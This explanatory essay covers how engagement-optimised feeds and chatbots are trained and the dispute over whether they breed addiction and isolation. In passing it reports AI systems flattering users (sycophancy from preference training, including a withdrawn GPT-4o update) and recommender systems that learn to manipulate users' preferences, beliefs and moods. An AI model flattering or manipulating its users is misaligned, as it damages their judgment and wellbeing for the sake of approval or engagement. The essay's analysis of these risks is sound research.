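# Engagement-optimised recommender systems: the dispute over addiction and flourishing

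## How feeds and chatbots are trained on what users do

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a large pool by predicting how that user will respond. These systems arrange the posts on Facebook and X and the videos on TikTok and YouTube. Most learn from what users do rather than from what leaves users better off. Pessimists expect these systems, together with newer AI chatbots, to isolate people and make them compulsive users. Optimists expect engineers, users and public institutions to redirect the same technology toward long-term wellbeing.

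Recommender systems date from the 1990s, when programs began to look for patterns across customers, such as "people who liked this also liked that". Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, distinguish recommendation from search, where the user types a query. People can't search for a news event they haven't heard of, so something has to choose for them. They also warn against treating "recommender system" and "social media" as synonyms. A platform affects people through its buttons, layout and other users as well as the order of its posts, so a finding about social media doesn't necessarily apply to ranking.

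### From a large pool to one screen

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a report by a group of academics and industry veterans, divide the work into four stages. First the platform removes items that break its rules. Then comes candidate generation, a quick and computationally cheap pass that picks plausible items for this user out of a pool that can run to billions. The ranking stage gives each candidate a number, the ranking score, and sorts by it. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the sorted list for other reasons, for example to keep one source from filling the screen. (Repetition may hold attention tonight and still drive people off the platform over a longer period.)

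X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example, because in August 2026 it released the working configuration of its default "For You" feed. Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") describes a component named Thunder, which fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, which search posts from all other accounts. Phoenix narrows millions of possible posts to a small set, then predicts the user's reaction to each one. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of an AI tool, reports that the system takes in a few thousand candidates per request. Scoring narrows these to 50, of which 35 reach the user and 15 are kept as spares in case later checks remove some.

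According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X withheld the components of the system that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not study them.

### Predictions, weights and the ranking score

Engagement means recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and sessions. Engineers train a model on a platform's enormous log of this behaviour to estimate how likely a given user is to take each action on a given item. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, by JOPR's count. Some are for unwelcome reactions, such as blocking the author, and a few estimate something other than a probability, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

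A simple formula then turns the predictions into one number:

score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

An invented example with three actions shows how much depends on the weights. For one user, the model gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like, a 0.01 chance of a comment and a 0.30 chance that the user watches to the end. For post B the figures are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.25. Suppose the platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a completed view 2:

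- Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.01) + (2 × 0.30) = 0.85
- Post B: (1 × 0.04) + (15 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.25) = 1.29

B goes first. Now cut the weight of a comment from 15 to 1 and leave everything else alone:

- Post A: 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.60 = 0.71
- Post B: 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.59

Changing how much a comment counts can change which post a feed ranks first, even when the posts, the user and the accuracy of the model's predictions stay the same. Engineers can use the log of past behaviour to estimate how likely a user is to comment, but not to determine how much a comment should count. Someone at the company has to set that weight, which means choosing what the system should reward.

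These are some of the weights in X's August 2026 configuration, as Antipov lists them:

| Predicted action by this viewer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to pass it on | 20 |
| Replies, quotes, or sends by direct message | 5 each |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Opens a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Marks "not interested" | −43.2 |
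| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The weight for a report multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. Within a day of the release, people had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to the code to correct them. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would barely affect the score. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it (invented figures again), the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

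The same caution applies to the large positive weights. Social Media Today, relaying an analysis by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, took the weight of 20 on a copied link to mean that the system mainly aims to drive shares. That may be true, but the weights alone don't establish it, because an action's effect on a post's score also depends on how likely the action is. Suppose a typical viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.02% chance of copying its link. The like then adds 0.01 to the score and the copied link adds 0.004, even though the copied link's weight is forty times as large. Comparing the actions' actual effects therefore requires their usual probabilities, for which X published only typical ratios.

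Platforms also change their weights often. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply counted for 27 times as much as a retweet when Twitter first published its formula in 2023. A revised list, reproduced in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, halved that to 13.5. In the 2026 configuration the ratio is 5. The fall may reflect a steady demotion of replies, but X also replaced the prediction model in the meantime. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes the January 2026 version as a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern chatbots) adapted from the Grok-1 language model. If the new model's probabilities run higher or lower than the old one's, the weights of different years are not on the same scale.

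The 2026 configuration also has a term for dwelling, or pausing over a post while scrolling, and this change is harder to explain away. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of such a term. He argued that a feed that rewards pausing will promote trashy material that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. JOPR gives the term's weight as 0.004 per predicted second, so a full predicted minute is worth 0.24, about half as much as a like predicted with certainty.

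After computing the weighted sum, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it. It also reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author, to 62.5% of the original for the second post, 43.75% for the third, and never below 25%.

Some companies use a neural network to produce the ranking score directly, with no visible list of weights, but engineers still decide how much each behaviour counts. Moehring and colleagues explain that engineers first write rules assigning a value to each past behaviour (so much for a follow, so much for a like) and then train the network to predict that value for new items. Either way, the system needs a reward, meaning the quantity its makers train it to increase. Stray and colleagues make this point in response to critics who say only that feeds should stop optimising for engagement, since engineers must then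 choose something else to optimise. The ranking formula can also include measures other than engagement. For example, a platform can ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answer, and give that prediction a weight like any other.

### How companies test a change

Engineers settle many of these choices by experiment. They assign users at random to two groups, show one group the existing feed and the other a changed version, and compare what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. To measure longer-term effects, a company may exempt some users, called a holdout group, from changes for a fixed period and compare them with everyone else at the end.

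The result depends on what the company measures. One common measure is retention, or whether users come back after days, weeks or months. TikTok's two main measures, according to Moehring and colleagues, are retention and time spent, although its ranking system predicts likes, comments and watching. The company therefore ranks posts by predicted behaviour, then uses measured behaviour to decide which version of the ranking to keep. A team could remove likes from its formula entirely and still produce an engagement-optimised feed if it kept only the changes that raised time spent.

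Companies choose these measures for commercial reasons. When people spend more time on a platform funded by advertising, it can show them more ads and collect more data for targeting. A subscription service needs customers to renew, so retention matters more to it than session length, though Stray and colleagues note that current designs struggle with such distant outcomes. Short tests make the problem worse, because a change that pleases people for two weeks but wears them out over a year will look like a success in a two-week experiment. Companies also reward product teams for short-term gains. For these reasons, Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdout experiments of at least twelve months and publish the results.

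All of these measures are proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what one cares about, as a school might use exam marks to gauge learning. Engagement is a reasonable proxy for interest, but it is less reliable when people act on impulse and regret it later.

### Chatbots and the approval of raters

A chatbot has no pool of posts to sort. It writes its answer, and companies shape how it writes in several steps. The model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Then comes training on human judgments, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or they give a single answer a rating. Engineers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a number to any answer. In the standard version, the gap between two answers' numbers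 fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers the first:

chance of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers. Equal numbers give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. The engineers then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model gives its answers higher numbers.

Approval can therefore serve as a training target for a chatbot, as engagement does for a feed. Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this training assumes that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. A rater can see at once that an answer is clear or kind, or that it saves an hour's work, but cannot see whether a student who gets fifty such answers learns less, or whether someone who brings every quarrel to a chatbot becomes worse at making up with friends.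 If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the training will also favour sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was sycophantic.

The parallel has limits. Comparing two answers is a more deliberate act than pausing on a video. The rater is often a paid worker rather than the person who will use the product. Companies can also give raters written standards, which may include marking down flattery. Denton and colleagues don't claim that training on preferences is the only cause of the harms they describe. But feeds and chatbots are both trained on signals that arrive within seconds or minutes, while the effects people worry about take months.

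### When the system can make the item

A feed can only show what somebody has made, however well it ranks posts. Moehring and colleagues point out that creators already shape their work to draw more engagement, but this takes time and effort, and each creator is guessing at what will succeed.

Generated video loosens this limit. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched the Sora app, both feeds of short videos that AI models produce from typed requests. A person still supplies the idea in these products, but the same technology would let a company go further. It could have a model generate many versions of a clip, score each for a particular user with the formula above, show the highest-scoring one, and train the generator on what the user did next. The ranking score would guide what gets made as well as what gets shown, and a clip might be seen by only one person. Because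 the supply of items that suit the weights would no longer run out, a poor choice of weights would matter more, as would a good choice if the reward tracked something the user valued.

### Heavy use, compulsive use and wellbeing

People on both sides of the dispute use the word "addiction" loosely for at least three conditions, including heavy use and compulsive use. Use is compulsive when a person wants to reduce it but doesn't manage to. A man who watches football clips for four hours every Sunday, and would do it again, is only a heavy user. A woman who opens an app for ten minutes each night, despite resolving each morning to stop, is a compulsive user, although she uses it for far less time. The platform's log shows the man as more engaged and doesn't record what either of them wanted.

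Clinical addiction is a narrower category, which requires evidence of serious harm as well as lost control. The closest model is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization includes in its current classification of diseases. The diagnosis requires impaired control over gaming, growing priority for gaming over other activities, and continued play despite bad consequences. The pattern must be severe enough to damage family life, work or other functioning, and must normally last at least twelve months. The classification has no equivalent entry for social media or chatbots. Someone may fail to cut back, and be quite unhappy about it, but still fall far short of such a threshold.

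Pleasure and wellbeing differ in a similar way. A funny video or a comforting answer does a person some real good, which likes and high ratings capture fairly well. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes. Denton and colleagues, drawing on established theories, associate it with functioning well and with a positive view of one's own life and relationships. Researchers who study feeds and chatbots mostly measure it by asking people about their life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, and symptoms of depression or anxiety. One funny video at one in the morning probably changes none of these, but a year of them might, if only through lost sleep, even if the viewer liked every video.

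Moehring and colleagues set platforms a slightly different target, long-term user value, meaning outcomes that fit what users want when they deliberate and look ahead. This is closer to wellbeing than watch time is, but it can still conflict with wellbeing. For example, a person may decide, after careful thought, to follow a distant war hour by hour because it seems right to bear witness, and become more anxious as a result. A feed that helped her do so would respect her considered wishes but worsen her score on an anxiety questionnaire.

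## Why pessimists expect dependence and isolation

Pessimists start from the gap between what people do on a screen and what they would choose after thinking it over. They end with a society that has fewer friendships and partnerships. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which in order goes roughly like this:

1. Behaviour is a poor guide to what people want on reflection. (A claim about people.)
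2. A system trained hard enough on behaviour will exploit the difference. (About machines.)
3. Repeated exposure changes the user. (About people, though one version is also about machines.)
4. Competition punishes any company that holds back. (About markets.)
5. Generative AI removes the limit on supply and can stand in for other people. (About machines, and about what people will accept as company.)
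6. Many individual choices then add up to fewer friendships and partnerships. (About people in groups.)

Dependence could follow from the claims about behaviour, optimisation and competition alone. Isolation would follow only if people also spent time on screens instead of with others, and enough of them did so to affect those around them.

### What people click and what they want

The Center for Humane Technology, which Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded, campaigns against manipulative technology. In its podcast episode *Echo Chambers of One*, the host Daniel Barcay says he wants to want to fall asleep over deep textbooks, but he seems to want to scroll YouTube. Economists call the preference his behaviour suggests a revealed preference, and the one he reports on reflection a stated preference.

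*Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) cites a Mozilla project that collected reports of YouTube videos people regretted watching and found the site's recommendations responsible for a disproportionate share. The reports came from volunteers, who were probably more annoyed with YouTube than most users, but the reports do show that people watch things they later wish they hadn't. If behaviour were a good guide to what people prefer, viewers who watched eight hours of video a day and stopped seeing their friends would be doing what they preferred, and only their friends would have reason to complain.

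Harris, who had been a magician as a child, testified in June 2019 at a hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019). He said that a magician needn't be cleverer than the audience, only know its weaknesses. A recommender system can exploit users' weaknesses without anyone at the company knowing them, because a model trained on the log will pick up that a user slows down for car crashes, whether or not she wants to see them. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* also links repeated checking to a steady stream of new items with unpredictable rewards. If the optimisation were weaker, the gap between what users click on and what they want would matter about as little as it does when people choose a magazine from a rack.

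Writers on internet forums often discuss superstimuli, which are artificial stimuli stronger than those our instincts evolved for. A common example is that male Australian jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles. Faggella, in *Generative AI and Human Reward Systems*, reasons similarly about games and social media, which he thinks owe much of their popularity to their addictive potential. The beetle shows that something can attract an animal without benefiting it. The example is a weaker guide to what people will do, since they can notice the problem and install software to block the app.

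### Whether the system changes the user

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can get more clicks by changing users than by pleasing them, because it is easier to supply a more predictable user with things to click. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, and counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

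Whether training would produce this result depends on how far into the future engineers reward clicks. Suppose a user with varied interests clicks on 10% of what she sees, but would click on 20% if she had a single obsession (all the figures here are invented). The system can show her post A, which has a 12% chance of a click, or post B, which has a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of starting the obsession. Training favours A if engineers reward only a click on that post, but it favours B if they reward clicks over the next hundred posts, because starting with B brings about 10.5 expected clicks and starting with A about 10.0.

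X's published formula is closer to the short-sighted case, but a company that keeps whichever version of its feed raises retention is still optimising for longer-term use, though slowly and manually.

Russell's critics mostly doubt the scale of the effect. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as he describes. But it argues that current systems would gain very little from making people predictable compared with showing them what they already like. A commenter replied that, for its notifications, Facebook had at least experimented with a method that can plan ahead. A Berkeley-led team that included Russell found that certain recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and moods, according to CITRIS, a University of California research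 centre. The team used simulated users, so the study shows what training can produce rather than what Facebook or TikTok does.

A feed could also change people without its algorithm being rewarded for it. Extreme posts may get more clicks, and someone who sees them every night may acquire a taste for them. People who write posts adapt too. Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. He argues that many problems blamed on human nature alone, or on algorithms alone, come from both. Engineers might solve Russell's problem by rewarding only the next click, but that wouldn't stop repeated exposure from forming a habit. If exposure doesn't change people at all, the harm should mostly end when they delete the app.

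### Why one company can't easily stop

Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee that attention is limited and that the advertising business always wants more, which produces a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". Suppose three video apps share two hours of someone's evening and one of them switches off autoplay. If the user then moves 20 minutes from that app to the other two, its company loses revenue and the user gains nothing. In written answers to the committee, Harris called the harms intrinsic to the business model. He compared the platforms' power over their users to that of doctors, lawyers and psychotherapists, who are bound by professional duties.

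The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch looked for the same pressure inside TikTok by analysing legal briefs that quote its internal documents. According to Machidon, they found that employees knew compulsive use was a problem, but that reducing it was "not a priority for any other team". Legal briefs are selective, so these passages are better evidence that some employees knew about the problem than of how the whole company weighed it.

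A law that bound every competitor could relieve the pressure, but *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and loss of skill as neglected AI risks, finds that most policy proposals against social media addiction leave out AI services. If considerate products can win customers without such a law, this part of the pessimists' argument fails, and the problem is only bad decisions at particular firms.

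### Video made to order, and company on demand

In *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from feeds that select videos to feeds that generate them. The paper, presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is a position paper, which defends a view rather than reporting an experiment. They expect new content to follow a viewer's reaction within seconds, and warn that if companies then reward engagement, the result could be "digital heroin", with adolescents at particular risk. They want governments to oversee such systems much as they control addictive substances, especially for minors.

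The optimiser in such a product could work without a theory of psychology. It could make the animals in a clip slightly cuter or the colours stronger, and keep the change if people watched for longer.

Khraishi and colleagues draw their evidence from neuroscience and clinical observations of social media use, so their forecast for generated video is an extrapolation from older products. Advertising may provide an early test of that forecast. *NextAds* (2026) proposes video adverts that a model generates as they are shown and refines based on viewers' responses. Its first small experiments showed promise but also revealed limitations in current models.

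Prediction at this level of detail may be harder than the pessimists assume. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) tested whether a model's estimate of the brain's response to a video could predict which moments viewers replay. The estimate added nothing beyond a moment's position in the video and simple features of the picture and sound. This is weak evidence against personalised tuning, because the replay data pooled all viewers and a platform can learn from one person's behaviour without modelling a brain. The expense of computing power may be another obstacle. OpenAI has closed its Sora app, and forum commenters disagree about whether it was showing restraint or just needed the computing power elsewhere.

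Many pessimists worry more about AI companions than about AI-generated video. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Barcay thinks companies that once competed for attention now compete for affection and intimacy. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The attachment economy is here*, Zak Stein sees disturbing cases of attachment to chatbots as symptoms of products that exploit the way people bond, and rejects the industry's view that they are rare exceptions. In a working paper cited by Harvard D3, Julian De Freitas of Harvard calls companions "hyper attachment" targets, an idea similar to the superstimulus, although he also studies how AI could support social connection.

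The campaign group Public Citizen puts average daily use of Character.AI, a popular companion app, as high as 93 minutes, 18 minutes more than TikTok. Companion apps and social media platforms may also merge. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Meta Plans To Crank the Dopamine Machine With Infinite AI-Generated Content* reports that a Meta executive expects AI characters to exist on the company's platforms much as ordinary accounts do, with their own profiles and posts.

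The MIT Media Lab's *We need to prepare for addictive intelligence* describes AI companions as superior because they draw on a vast store of human charm, and submissive because they ask for nothing back. It questions whether people can meaningfully consent to such a relationship, especially when for many "the alternative is nothing at all". That last point also counts against the pessimists, because someone with no one to talk to doesn't lose a friend by talking to a chatbot, at least at first. If companions appeal mainly to people in that position, and AI-generated clips prove no more absorbing than human-made ones, generative AI adds little to the harm that feeds already do.

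### How quiet evenings add up

Pessimists expect time with a screen or a chatbot to displace time with people. Small changes in what individuals do could have a larger effect on how often they meet, because a meeting takes two. If two friends are each willing to go out on 80% of evenings, independently of each other, both are willing on 64%. If a pleasant alternative at home lowers each person's figure to 60%, both are willing on only 36%. Each is willing to go out on a quarter fewer evenings, but their possible evenings together have fallen by 44%. Real friends coordinate, which softens the effect, but the same reasoning applies to dating and to clubs that need a minimum number of members.

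Haidt describes a version of this trap in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that smartphones and social media replaced a childhood of play with friends, and he blames the change for much of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression. Parents who refuse to give their child a phone can't restore that childhood on their own, because the other children already spend their time on phones.

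But if screens mostly take time from television or boredom, people could become dependent without becoming more isolated.

### How bad, and for how many

In the strong forecast, most people become unable to quit these apps. *GTFO of the social internet before you can't*, a story on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI that rewrites a video app's ranking many times an hour and keeps whatever works. Average use reaches about 8.5 hours a day, more than half of a 16-hour waking day. The main character gets little pleasure from the app and loses touch with a friend who needs his help. The author, writing before OpenAI announced its Sora app in September 2025, thought this could happen within two years, but in the comments calls it likely for a large percentage of working people, not everyone. One reader replied that the story describes chronic misery comparable to the hardships of farm and factory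 life, which also brought large benefits.

The moderate forecast is that the systems will harm a large minority and leave everyone else somewhat lonelier. Szalavitz (2026), in *Having struggled with addiction, I'm staying away from AI chatbots*, cites research suggesting that about 15% of North Americans already meet criteria for social media addiction, and expects chatbots to be even more addictive. The legal scholar Robert Mahari, in Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, worries that personalised content made in real time could damage "some people's" ability to relate to others, and says that the dose matters a lot. Researchers also dispute the word "addiction". Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) describes the evidence that generative AI has addictive properties as strong, but notes that others prefer "problematic use".

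The strong forecast needs every step of the argument to hold for most people. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all six being true would be 26%. The moderate forecast could be right even if some steps failed. For example, generated video might prove unpopular while ordinary feeds and companions kept harming the most susceptible people. Evidence that 15% of people struggle to cut back therefore supports the moderate forecast but has little bearing on the strong one.

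The pessimists also disagree about what would help. Russell wants to change what machines optimise, while Harris focuses on the business model. Haidt wants parents, schools and lawmakers to work together to delay children's access, so that no family has to act alone. Machidon thinks better design is necessary but insufficient, since recommender systems reduce people to what can be measured. The LessWrong author advises leaving the social internet now. Most of these writers think dependence and isolation are avoidable, and the Center for Humane Technology's *What's at Stake* says society need not resign itself to them.

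### Novels, radio and television

Critics reply that societies survived earlier media that raised similar fears. Eighteenth-century German writers warned of a "reading addiction" among novel readers. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston judged more than half of the children she studied to be severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Marie Winn called television *The Plug-In Drug* in 1977. The Markup's *An essential guide for mindful posting* (2024) discusses the work of the media scholars Whitney Phillips and Ryan Milner, who see many of the bad feelings around social media as intensified versions of anxieties much older than computers.

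Pessimists answer that earlier media did not adapt to each user. A novel has the same words for every reader, and a broadcaster sends one programme to millions, whereas a feed can respond to the viewer's last swipe. Szalavitz adds that chatbots are the first technology able to simulate empathy without limits, because they are always available and never get tired or impatient.

The difference is real, but it is partly one of degree, because television executives also used ratings to decide what to make more of. It is a reason to think that feeds and chatbots could do more harm than television did, but it does not show how much harm they do.

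The critics also assume that the earlier fears were groundless. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam guessed that television and other electronic entertainment accounted for perhaps a quarter of the decline in American civic life. If he was right, something like the moderate forecast has already come true with television, which did not tailor its programmes to each viewer.

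## Why optimists expect these systems to be redirected

Most of the optimists discussed here admit that today's feeds waste people's time or do worse. They expect this to change, for three reasons that are often conflated. Some think users will leave products they regret using, so companies that want to keep customers for years will have to serve them better. Engineers point out that they choose the reward a system is trained to maximise, and can choose a better one. Others expect people, families and governments to adjust, as they did to earlier technologies.

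One of these arguments can fail while the others hold. Engineers might find an excellent reward function that no company gains from using. Parents might keep phones out of bedrooms even if companies never change.

### Users who leave

The market argument has four premises: users can tell, at least after some months, that a product leaves them worse off; they can leave it; the company's income depends on their staying; and something better is available.

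Suppose an aggressive video app earns $12 a month from each user, and 5% of its users quit each month (all these figures are invented). The average user then stays 20 months and brings in $240. A calmer version earns $10 a month and loses 3% of its users each month, so the average user stays about 33 months and brings in $333. A company that looked far enough ahead would choose the calmer version even if it cared nothing for anyone's wellbeing. But this argument depends on whether regret makes people leave. If people regret using the aggressive app but leave it no sooner than the calmer one, it brings in $400 per user and earns more than the calmer version.

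The economist Tyler Cowen said on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, that Facebook's users are customers and "you want to please your customers" (*Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media (Ep. 209)*, 2024). Haidt, his guest, objected that they don't pay Facebook anything. Cowen replied that they are both users and customers. That is a fair point, though a limited one, since Facebook can't show adverts to people who have left.

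The best reply to the objection that people keep buying things they regret comes from Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. They call today's feeds "extremely addictive" but think that aligned recommender systems, which serve what users would want with more information and more time to think, are inevitable. They think nobody has built one because the research is too hard and risky for one company to fund and competitors would share the benefits, though another reason may be that it would earn little. They compare the research to AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular for recognising images. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but it invested heavily once the method worked.

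On this account, someone who keeps opening a feed she regrets is like a diner who keeps returning to the only restaurant in town. We can't infer from her visits what she would do if a second one opened.

I find the reply only partly convincing when applied to cigarettes, since not smoking was always available, and cheaper.

 

Many smokers who wanted to stop still didn't, and smoking fell in rich countries only over decades of health warnings, taxes and bans, which were a form of adaptation rather than the market at work. The reply also makes the prediction impossible to refute until someone builds the better feed. A fair test would offer people a feed that they prefer on reflection, with the same friends and videos and at the same price. If they drifted back to the one they regret, the market argument would be seriously weakened. Vendrov and Nixon put the chance that their model is badly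 wrong at about 30%.

Szymielewicz (2024) argues in *Safe by Default* that the dominant platforms profit by putting engagement ahead of safety. If so, a company could have a better design available and still not use it.

Haidt has a different objection, which doesn't assume any lack of self-control. He told Cowen about a study of college students by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. Students wanted to be paid about $50 to quit TikTok or Instagram alone (Haidt was quoting from memory), but most were willing to pay for a plan in which most of the school would quit together. These students can see the problem, but leaving alone would cut them off from everyone else.

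Cowen expects small groups to get around this. He said more and more children will "secede from the bad parts of social media", much as he and his high-school friends skipped parties and enjoyed themselves anyway. A group of five friends would have to persuade only each other. That may be enough for a group as close as Cowen's, but it doesn't help a child who hasn't found such friends yet.

### A different reward

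The engineers begin their case with repairs that companies have already made. Early recommender systems often ranked items by predicted clicks, which favoured lurid headlines on poor articles. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how Yahoo and Facebook then began measuring how long a reader stayed on a page before coming back. Later, Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained models on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, and such systems worked better than those that used only measures designed by hand.

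In most such repairs, designers notice and name a problem, build a way to detect it, and adjust the ranking so that users see less of it. The method also works for things designers want more of, such as civil conversation.

Stray and colleagues nevertheless think the practice is inadequate. Each repair can take months or years, and designers tend to fix the problems that they and their friends notice. A repair can also create a new problem. For example, a company that optimises for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

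They want engineers to learn values directly from the people affected. A platform could show a user a summary of her past month and, after she has thought about it, ask her to rate how well it matched her goals. Some in the industry call a version of this "the regret test". Groups could also settle trade-offs together. In one project for a volunteer food-delivery service, drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how the service should match donations to recipients. The project's designers reported a better distribution, and participants thought it was fairer.

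Language models make this kind of feedback easier to use. An engineer learns from a like that one person approved of one post. If the same person types "less politics after ten, I can't sleep", a language model can work out what to change and when. Before ChatGPT existed, Vendrov and Nixon proposed that a user could tell the feed she wanted to spend more time with friends, and it would alert her to social events nearby. OpenAI, promoting its own product, promised that users could steer the Sora feed in plain words.

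The engineering argument holds only if people's considered judgments are a better guide to their wellbeing than their clicks, enough people supply those judgments, models can predict them, and whoever runs the feed acts on them. If the argument is right, people will regret less of their use without abandoning the product. It would fail if signals based on these judgments proved no better than clicks as a proxy for wellbeing, or if companies dropped the new ranking whenever use fell.

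Getting people to supply the feedback is already a problem. Vendrov and Nixon say that almost nobody uses Facebook's detailed settings, because they take too much effort. In their 2022 survey, Stray and colleagues add that controls with no effect can make users more satisfied, while users may not notice large effects from controls that work. A company that only asked people whether they felt in control could therefore conclude that a control worked when it did nothing.

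Vendrov and Nixon warn that engineers could use better tools to increase the anger in a feed as well as reduce it, and that a system that can model people's long-term goals could become more deeply embedded in their lives.

Many people who work on better rewards think these systems can be improved, but expect harm if nobody does this work. Szymielewicz wants feeds designed around people and blames the current business model for the damage. Moehring and colleagues also think better designs are within reach, though investors and advertisers reward companies for the opposite. Vendrov and Nixon are more hopeful. They expect the market to make this change eventually, but think 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring the turning point three years closer.

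They also tried to estimate the harm caused by the delay. People spend roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on the largest services, equivalent to 100 million people using them around the clock. If aligned systems made that time 1% better, each year of delay would lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life. Vendrov says he has very low confidence that the numbers mean anything, and in 2021 the two added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommender systems was weak.

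Some of these optimists have worked for the companies concerned. The 2022 survey has authors from Meta, Google and Spotify. Earlier versions of the 2021 paper omitted Vendrov's and Nixon's names because of a decision by their employer. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes how outside researchers have worked with Meta staff on a Facebook feed that responds to volunteers' feedback over several months.

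### People who adjust

Cowen argued mainly that children would adapt. If screens make them so miserable, he asked Haidt, "why are they so failing to maximize?" He suggested that an AI agent would soon read a teenager's messages and feeds for her and give her a summary, perhaps through earbuds. He thought this might cut screen time to a half or a third within two or three years, and that children would spend the saved time with friends. They recorded the conversation in February 2024, so the forecast can be checked by February 2027.

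Haidt replied that AI would only make the trap more enticing. He worries less about the screen than about what it displaces, and calls the phone an "experience blocker". He also doubted that friendships would do well if friends let software keep up with each other's lives for them.

A digest saves time for people who open a feed to find something out. It helps much less when someone opens the feed out of boredom, because a summary of funny videos is not very entertaining. The digest would itself be a recommender system, and if advertisers paid for it, its makers would be tempted to optimise it for engagement too.

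Cowen's broader argument is that people adjusted to fire, farming and cities, and that the benefits were enormous though the early stages were hard. Haidt asked whether children would adapt to a diet without vitamin C, and Cowen answered that the Aztecs did, by treating their maize. But that treatment, soaking maize in alkaline water, prevents pellagra by making niacin available and does nothing for scurvy. The corrected example partly supports Cowen, since Mexicans had a remedy without knowing any chemistry, but it also supports Haidt, because Europeans who took up maize without the soaking suffered from pellagra for generations.

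For adaptation to work, people must notice the harm, be able to respond, and do so faster than the product changes. Feeds keep changing, unlike fire, which stayed the same while people learned to handle it. If Cowen is right, compulsive use and its harms should peak and then fall as families gain experience and better tools. He would be wrong if better tools and rules were in wide use for years and the harms didn't fall.

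Cowen and Haidt disagreed less than their tone suggested. Cowen thought Instagram probably leaves girls aged 12 to 14 worse off. Haidt accepted that people might be thriving in 30 to 50 years, but he expected a "gigantic" dip first, and a recovery in 2060 would come too late for anyone who is 13 now.

Haidt has also done much to bring about adaptation. He proposes no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools, and far more unsupervised play. WNYC Studios' *Social Media Goes to Court* credits *The Anxious Generation* with inspiring the first national law to verify the age of social media users, and with encouraging school districts to restrict phones. By April 2026, Australia's social media ban for under-16s had been in force for four months, and France and Malaysia had passed their own bans, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In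 conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026).

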